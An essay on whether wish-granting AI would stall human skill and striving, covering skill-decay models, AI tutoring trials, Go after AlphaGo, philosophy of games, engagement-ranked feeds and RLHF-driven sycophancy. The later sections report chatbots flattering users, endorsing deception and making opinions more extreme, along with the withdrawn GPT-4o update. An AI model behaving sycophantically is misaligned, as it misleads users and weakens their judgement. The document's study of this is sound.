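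Measurements of real skills suggest roughly how long a period might be. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* fits a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills and gets half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. At 10% a period, Ruth's skill halves in about 6.6 periods, so ten idle periods would be roughly ten weeks for a cognitive skill and five months for a physical one. The comparison is loose because Ruth's skill decays toward zero, while the fitted curve levels off before then, and its half-life is the time people take to lose half of what they will eventually lose.

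Other skills may fade much more slowly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates forgetting rates of 0.002 to 0.047 across four areas. If Ruth's rate were 0.002 instead of 0.1, she would have 98 left after ten idle periods, and at 0.047 she would have 62. However, the periods in that work vary from single sessions to months. By the paper's own account, each estimate also rests on a single point in time, which makes a good fit almost automatic.

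Recovery is easy in the toy model. If Ruth returns to full effort after ten idle periods, her skill climbs from 35 to 77 over the next ten. In practice, people who lose a skill may keep relying on AI because they now work badly without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) discusses models in which a population can settle into either high skill with little use of AI or low skill with heavy use, depending on its history. The paper's own model adds people who sometimes try the other option at random, which keeps the population from getting stuck permanently. That suggests a permanent halt would be less likely if even a few people kept cooking out of curiosity.

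### How likely is this?

Yudkowsky has long thought that AI is much more likely to kill people than to make them too comfortable. In his 2004 paper, he argues that builders careless enough to give a powerful AI a foolish goal would also get the engineering wrong. An AI trained on pictures of smiling humans, for example, would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces instead of keeping everyone happy. He writes that most such builders won't trap people in comfort, because "they're just gonna kill ya". A trap would require the "improbable event" of someone solving the hard technical problems without thinking through what to ask for.

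This argument applies less well to an AI that grants wishes. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a trap is Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, where the robots override what people want. His reasoning also assumes a goal so foolish that only an incompetent builder would choose it. Giving people what they ask for isn't obviously foolish, and a skilled, careful company might choose it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later considered a case closer to the worry. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. Such an AI would produce a "stagnant and boring future" in which the same best day repeats forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this plausible, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly keep the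 AI from acting until they had finished. That assumes the engineers would notice what was missing, which they might not if the people they tested the AI on were satisfied.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if an AI cared just slightly about "free people getting what they want". The AI might fulfil all of people's apparent preferences, including spiteful ones they might have outgrown. Or it might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, as a fixed-target AI would. They offer these as examples, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

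Other writers describe a slower process that doesn't require superintelligence. Rousse thinks current AI systems already "overwhelmingly cater" to what people want, and expects them to produce ease without meaning if designers continue this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about people losing influence as AI develops step by step. It only partly supports the worry about granted wishes, since its extreme case is a culture that serves purposes unrelated to human flourishing.

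If developers did solve the technical problems, much would depend on how carefully they had chosen the AI's goal. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, says that people working on superintelligence have paid surprisingly little attention to what a good world after it would look like. MacAskill argues against aiming for any specific utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future is. If the engineering succeeds but developers have neglected the question of what a good world would look like, a comfortable failure becomes more likely.

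None of these writers estimates the probability of the comfortable outcome. A permanent, worldwide halt seems unlikely because it would require a superintelligence that reliably serves everyone and a population in which almost nobody keeps striving. A partial decline, in which many people lose skills that AI has made unnecessary, would require only ordinary products and is much more plausible. It could also make the catastrophe that Yudkowsky fears more likely, since people who had relied on AI for years might be worse at noticing when it was going wrong.

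## Do people keep learning and striving when help is always there?

Researchers can test part of this prediction by giving people AI help, taking it away, and measuring what they can still do. The results vary a lot, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the AI did the work for people or got them to do it themselves.

### Students who could ask for the answer

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly a thousand students. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, then the students practised on set problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

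Only the practice stage differed between classes. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but the model was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to offer hints without giving away the answer. The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

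| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did much better in practice but scored 17% lower than the textbook group on the exam, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and did no detectable harm, but its users didn't learn more than the textbook group.

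Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did harm because students used it as a crutch. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave a correct answer only 51% of the time, so it might also have done harm by teaching mistakes, but the researchers found little sign that students did worst on the exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong.

The students misjudged how they had done. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. This supports the suggestion that people may not complain about losing skills because they don't notice the loss.

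### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied effort as well as skill in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three.

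On the last three problems, the people who had lost the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who never had it. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping mostly meant that people didn't want to try.

Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if they had the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short pretest before anyone had help. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the AI solving 71% of the problems and the others solving 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and both gaps widened again. People who had lost the AI solved 76% of the questions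 and skipped 8%, against 89% and 1% for the others.

At the end of the second experiment, people who had the AI said how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Later solved without it | Later skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Comparison group, never offered AI) | – | 77% | 7% |

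People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so we can't conclude that asking for hints protects them. Those who ignored it did better than the comparison group, even though neither group used any AI. They were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, and three easy pretest questions didn't detect the difference. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

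Working adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the developers who used AI learned much less and finished little or no faster. The study had only 52 participants, and the lowest scores came from those who handed the task over to the AI, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes.

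The same paper compares newer and older cohorts of learners. Newer cohorts practise in a way that looks like working with AI, while established users don't seem to have switched. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference. If AI did cause it, the people most at risk are those who haven't yet learned the skill.

### Skills people already have

The best evidence about people who are already skilled comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancers. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, the doctors used it on some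 days and not on others.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

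This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination also hardly changed.

A later study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the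 researchers found no real change between the first and last periods, so the beginners had neither learned from the tool nor lost skill because of it.

The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but the two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors had begun to miss. The tool also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, so they had little reason to rely on it.

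*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with such a tool did better later when they worked independently, but the study included only six doctors. Overall, there is stronger evidence that AI stops people from acquiring a skill than that it takes away one they already have.

### Tutors that make people do the work

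Other trials found that AI help increased learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students about surface tension and fluid flow. Students learned one topic from an AI tutor and the other in a class where they worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. They learned significantly more in less time with the AI tutor.

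The tutor set the same activities as the class, and Kestin supplied it with the feedback he had planned to give in person. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the tutor was also instructed to get students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer. So it spared students the waiting and some of the confusion, but they still had to make most of the effort.

AI tutors also do well against human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, over two months in summer 2026. Students gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones, to within a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a wide margin, since the harm in the Turkish trial was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

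Gains can also show up in ordinary school exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 759 secondary students in Nigeria, in which some practised English with a chatbot. Those who did scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others on an English test taken without AI, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam. Some of this gain may come from the practice itself, if the other students practised less.

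An AI can improve learning without explaining anything. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system chose which practice problems each student should do next. With no extra teaching time, those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam than students who did the problems in a fixed order. They seem to have done better because they were more engaged in the practice.

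In all these cases, the learner still did the thing she was trying to learn. If Ruth is learning a piano piece, an AI can choose the piece, slow down the recording and tell her that her left hand is late, and she will probably learn faster. If it plays the piece for her, she gets no practice. The same help can support learning or replace it, depending on what the learner is trying to learn. A calculator replaces practice for a child learning arithmetic, but frees up time for a physics student.

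Difficulty isn't useful in itself either. A student who is completely stuck may learn nothing from another hint, so a tutor that never gives the answer could fail her, though in a different way from one that always does. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether guarded tutors change their help when a student stays stuck.

This poses a difficulty for an AI that gives people what they want. A student who types "What is the answer?" has said what she wants at that moment. GPT Base tried to answer her, while GPT Tutor was built to withhold the answer. Withholding it gives her what she wants only if she also wants to learn, and in the Turkish study the teachers and researchers had decided on her behalf that she did.

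### Short trials and single skills

Most of these studies lasted weeks at most. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors* cites a meta-analysis in which 31 of 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less, and about 89% of the comparisons had fewer than 100 students in each group. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. The studies with positive results are also short-term. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors checked the AI's messages, describes its design as "only a partial glimpse at the broader trajectory of learning".

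The studies also measure one skill at a time, so we don't know whether someone who gives up on fractions after using AI also becomes less willing to take up carpentry. A general loss of willingness to learn would be much worse than giving up on fractions.

The AI systems were also far weaker than one that meets every want. More reliable answers might be more tempting, so the Turkish result could understate the danger from later models. But even with a perfect maths assistant, those students would still have needed grades, friends and eventually a job. In each trial, somebody else decided when people had to manage without the AI, whereas if an AI met every want, there might be no exam and nobody to take the AI away.

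The trials therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about what happens to a skill when people stop making an effort at it, but much less about whether people would make an effort if they didn't need anything.

### Go and chess after the machines won

Board games come closer to testing that, because machines can already find better moves than the best human players. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Within a few years, anyone could download a program that played better than any human.

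Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, players also made more novel moves, meaning moves that nobody had played before in the recorded games, and those moves were better than earlier novel moves.

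Because a program scored the moves, players could raise their scores by memorising what programs play, and some of the improvement is presumably copying. The increase in novel moves suggests that copying doesn't explain all of it. Go players had inherited centuries of opinion about which openings were sound, and they learned from the programs that some of it was wrong. At least in this case, a superhuman AI seems to have restarted the development of a part of human culture.

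Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. For him, at least, part of the reason to strive had been the chance to be the best of all, which practice could no longer give him.

Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today a phone can beat any human. By the end of 2022, the website Chess.com had 100 million member accounts. Many of those accounts are surely inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many new players. Still, the game's popularity 25 years after Kasparov's loss suggests that people's interest in chess doesn't depend entirely on humans being the best at it.

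Unlike most of life, both games have rules that forbid help. Players can study with a program, but they have to compete without it. A player who consults an engine during a game is cheating, and other players will throw him out. Chess has stayed difficult because its players enforce this rule together, whereas Ruth, alone on her sofa, has nobody to enforce one for her.

Professional Go players also still stand to lose prize money, rank and a living if they stop trying. The history of Go since AlphaGo is good evidence that people keep learning when a machine can do something better, but weaker evidence about whether people who lack nothing would.

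### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits took up this question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue with Aesop's grasshopper, who played all summer and is now starving because he refuses on principle to work. The grasshopper defends a definition of games and argues that in a perfect world people would have nothing to do but play them.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player aims at some state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way of getting there, which in golf would be to carry the ball over and drop it in. The player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. Someone who takes a long way home because the bridge is out isn't playing a game, since she would use the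 bridge if she could.

Suits imagines a world in which machines produce whatever anyone wants on request. Nobody has to work, nobody has psychological troubles left to cure, and the machines can answer every question people have. Any activity that people valued only for its results has lost its point, so they are left with activities they value for their own sake. Suits thinks any of these that involves striving must be a game, because every obstacle in this world is unnecessary.

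Games in this world could include more than sports like golf. A man could still build a house, although he could have had one immediately, and a scientist could still work on a problem if she refused to look up the solution. They would be doing what carpenters and scientists do now, but as games. If Suits is right, an AI that met every want could leave people with as much difficulty as they liked.

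In the book, the Grasshopper himself has doubts about whether this perfect world would last. In a vision, he sees its builders and scientists conclude that their lives are only games, and that such lives are hardly worth living. They then begin to delude themselves that a house built by hand is worth more, or that a scientific problem solved long ago still needs solving. So chosen difficulty may work only for people who can care about something they know doesn't matter.

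Suits's scientist will get better at science, perhaps as good as any scientist who ever lived, but human knowledge won't grow, because the answer was available before she started. Games could therefore keep individual skill growing even after people had stopped adding to science. People could still add to the arts, since an AI can't already have the particular song that someone would have written.

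### When should an AI leave a problem unsolved?

Yudkowsky's essay "High Challenge" (2008) begins with a joke about the same future. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games. The games take effort, so people get programs to help them play. Making the games easy in the first place would be simpler, and eventually a game is just a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever.

He still thinks some problems should be solved for people. If someone has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients matter more than her project. But a goal like that can't give life a purpose in the long run, because it ends once it's achieved. He thinks people need goals that are good to pursue and not just good to reach. So he would rather get rid of low-quality work to make room for high-quality work than get rid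 of all work.

In Yudkowsky's terms, people should value a "4D" state, which includes how things came about, as well as a "3D" state, which is how things are at one moment. It matters to a runner that the other runners are real, that she could lose, and that she runs on her own strength. A commenter objected that memories are part of how things are now, so anyone who remembers the race already has everything of value in the 3D state. But a machine could give her the memory of a race she never ran. Yudkowsky would say she had missed something, but someone who cares only about experiences would disagree, as in the earlier dispute about the $250.

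Another commenter pointed out a difference between games and the world that is more relevant to development. An extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is an invention in real life, but in a computer game it is usually considered cheating, and the designers will remove it. Players can get very skilled, but only in ways the designers had in mind. Go is a partial exception, since its rules are simple enough that players are still finding things nobody planned.

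In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do anything people can do and can also alter their bodies and brains. Losing their jobs would make people redundant only in a shallow sense, because they could turn to leisure. But much leisure also has a practical purpose. People go to the gym to get fit and read books to learn things, and in a solved world a pill or a change to the brain could produce the same results.

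This possibility also weakens the worry about stagnation. If a machine could give Ruth the skill of a concert pianist overnight, her skill would have developed without any difficulty. She wouldn't have gained the patience that comes from practising, unless the machine gave her that too.

Bostrom's answer is partly that people can adopt goals that include the effort of reaching them, which he calls artificial purpose. If Ruth wants to learn a sonata by ordinary practice, a shortcut wouldn't give her what she wants. An AI that grants wishes could only help her practise, and would have to let her struggle.

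Some people would find it hard to care about a goal they had made up. Bostrom suggests that the technology of a solved world could make them care. He also thinks some purposes could come from other people. Ruth's mother might want Ruth herself to play at her birthday, and then no machine could take Ruth's place. People might also keep up a tradition, or honour someone who has died, in ways that require their own effort. These purposes last only as long as others keep wanting something from us. If an AI gave Ruth's mother a companion whose playing she liked better, it would give her what she wanted and take away one of Ruth's reasons to practise.

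### How many people would choose difficulty?

A chosen difficulty differs from a need because people can drop it whenever they like. A farmer who feels lazy in spring ploughs anyway, because otherwise he will go hungry in winter. A person who has set herself a challenge can quit on the first bad evening, and the skills that take longest to learn involve the most bad evenings. Clubs, teachers and rivals can make quitting harder, since she may lose their respect, and this is perhaps one reason people seek them out. That respect is still a real stake of a kind, because an AI can't simply provide it.

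The available figures show what some people do when an easy option is in front of them, though they don't measure willingness to strive in a world without need. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12% didn't use the AI and another 27% used it for hints, so about two in five did some of the work themselves. They were doing fractions for $3.40, which few of them probably cared about, and people would presumably try harder at something they had chosen. On the other hand, they had just agreed to do their best, and the session lasted only 15 minutes.

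Students have more reason to care. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites surveys of college students in science and engineering in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. These figures are self-reported, and students may have overstated the first use because it reflects better on them. FutureEd, an education policy centre, reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about "cognitive surrender", their term for letting AI do the thinking that leads to learning.

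If these proportions are roughly right, a large minority of people would go on choosing difficulty, and perhaps a majority would in the activities they love. That should be enough to preserve most skills somewhere, since a few thousand devoted pianists could pass on how to play. But most people would be devoted to only one or two activities and would let the AI give them the answer in everything else. They would keep developing the ordinary abilities that nobody takes up as a hobby, such as settling a quarrel or managing money, only if the people around them still expected it.

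## Do recommendation systems and chatbots already serve impulse over considered wishes?

In the experiments on learning, the AI did people's work only when they asked it for an answer. A recommendation system picks the next post or video without being asked, based on what a person has clicked and watched before. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that more than 5 billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. Social media feeds are therefore the largest existing trial of machines that predict what people want and give them more of it.

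### How a feed learns from clicks

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which means anything a user does with a post that the company can record. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In outline, such a system works like this:

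1. The company logs what each user did with the posts she saw.
2. It trains a model on the logs to predict how likely she is to do each of these things with a new post.
3. It combines the predictions into one score per post and shows her the posts with the highest scores.
4. It adds her reactions to the log and trains the model again.

Engineers also try out changes on a random share of users, and engagement is usually a large part of how they judge the result.

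Suppose Ruth's feed can show her either a piano lesson or a clip of a wedding cake collapsing. If asked, she would choose the lesson. But the model predicts an 80% chance that she will finish the clip and a 30% chance that she will finish the lesson, so the feed shows the clip first. She watches it, and the model then predicts a higher chance that she will finish the next clip of a falling cake.

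This result follows from what the log contains, even if nobody intends it. A click takes a fraction of a second, so it often records what caught Ruth's eye before she had thought about it. The log doesn't record whether she regrets the evening at midnight. If the lesson is so good that she closes the app and goes to practise, the log shows a short session, which looks like a failure. Companies could ask users what they think of each post, but survey answers are much rarer than clicks.

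### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. In their model, the platform has this problem even though it only wants to make its users happy, so advertising and greed aren't the cause.

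The user in the model has a deliberate system and an impulsive one. Each item gives her a value v for as long as she is still interested, and W is what she would have got from spending that time elsewhere. After each item she stays interested with probability q. Left to her deliberate system, she would leave as soon as she had had enough. But each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive system, and then she goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average, this gives:

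items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she sat through afterwards, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 (invented numbers), and let the platform make its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Total items | Net value to her |
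|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | – | – | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The platform sees only the total. As p rises, sessions nearly double in length, and the platform has good reason to think its users are happier, until they abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user no net value.

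Longer sessions can also be a sign that users are better off. If she stayed for 19 items because better content kept her interested, and not because it hooked her, her net value would be 19 instead of 1. Some content is moreish because it is good, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best thing a platform can do for its users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, because a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does little harm.

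In the model, the deliberate system's preferences are by assumption the person's real ones. Ruth might think it over and conclude that an evening of watching cakes collapse was just what she needed. Only the users of real feeds can tell us whether those feeds are more like chips or salad.

### What people say about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read the tweets from both sets in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

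The ranked tweets were angrier than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, but users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06, and rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents. Still, a feed that follows people's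 considered wishes could show them less criticism of their own views.

People also seem to notice the difference between what tempts them and what they would like to be reading. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained models to predict how much a person "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read a news article. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 people. For 2,504 of them, the two kinds of recommendation differed:

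| | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

The ideal model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the scandal more, but they were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service that recommended the tips. A company that judged the services by clicks would have dropped the one its customers valued more. But the experiment covered only a single article, and people might soon tire of a feed full of finance tips.

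What people say they want depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants interviewed about their wishes preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When participants filled in a structured form instead, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a real preference. People may need a conversation before they can say what they want from a feed, and a chatbot could easily provide one.

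In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as posts that bridge political divides or news from credible sources. Hostility between political camps fell slightly, but well-being didn't change, and users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers chose what to promote, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if users chose for themselves. But it does suggest we shouldn't assume that a feed designed with better intentions will make people better off.

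### Time people would rather have back

People can state a wish without acting on it, so it helps to know what they will do or pay to fulfill it. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults install an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

In one experiment, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of certain apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than participants who hadn't been paid. This suggests that habit drives some of the use, since cutting back for a while made it easier to keep use down.

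Other participants could set daily limits on their own apps, starting the next day. They had no financial reason to, but 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, although people who simply wanted to scroll would have no use for it.

Allcott and colleagues put the results into an economic model and estimate that 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems that habit had made worse. The amount was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and over 100 for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

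The researchers recruited these people through a Facebook advertisement in the first months of the pandemic and guided them through setting their limits. But short videos have spread widely since then, so today's feeds may well be harder to stop using.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Chatbots can acquire a similar bias towards pleasing answers, called sycophancy, through RLHF. If raters like agreement even a little more than they should, the reward model will score it higher, and training will push the chatbot towards it. Suppose Ruth sends a chatbot a recording and asks whether she is ready to play at her mother's birthday. The chatbot could praise her feeling for the music or tell her that her left hand drags. If enough people in her position rate the praise higher, later versions will tend to praise players whether or not they are ready.

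In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue more generally in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that training on preference rankings takes no account of values, and that the preferences people express needn't match what helps them flourish.

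The overly supportive GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company later said that its automated tests had looked good and that users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but that a few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. It also thought that rewarding the model for users' ratings had weakened another part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

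When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. This complicates the story, because those users had thought about what they lost and asked for it back rather than clicking on impulse, though many of them probably missed the model's warmth more than its flattery.

Experiments suggest that flattery affects people's judgement as well as their mood. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right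 and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics among 3,285 participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

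Both teams measured opinions and intentions shortly after a conversation, and nobody knows how long the effects last. But flattery is more directly connected to development than collapsing cakes are. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may learn something about herself if a friend tells her that she was unfair. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't tell her that, and she will probably think it gave her good advice.

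### What courts and regulators have decided

By late 2026, the law on addictive design mostly concerned minors. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded a young woman $6 million. Of thousands of such cases, hers was the first to reach trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state and territory. In the second Los Angeles case, Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs days before the trial, and with the other after jury selection had begun in October. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that this left Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial. The companies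 deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

Under the August settlement, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block both apps from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent agrees to lift the limits. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay or choose a feed that doesn't use Meta's algorithm, but they have to do so themselves. Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices* objects that this leaves families to manage what the company built. The phone experiment partly supports the objection. Most participants set limits when somebody guided them through it, but few people use the existing tools on platforms and phones, which they have to find in a settings menu.

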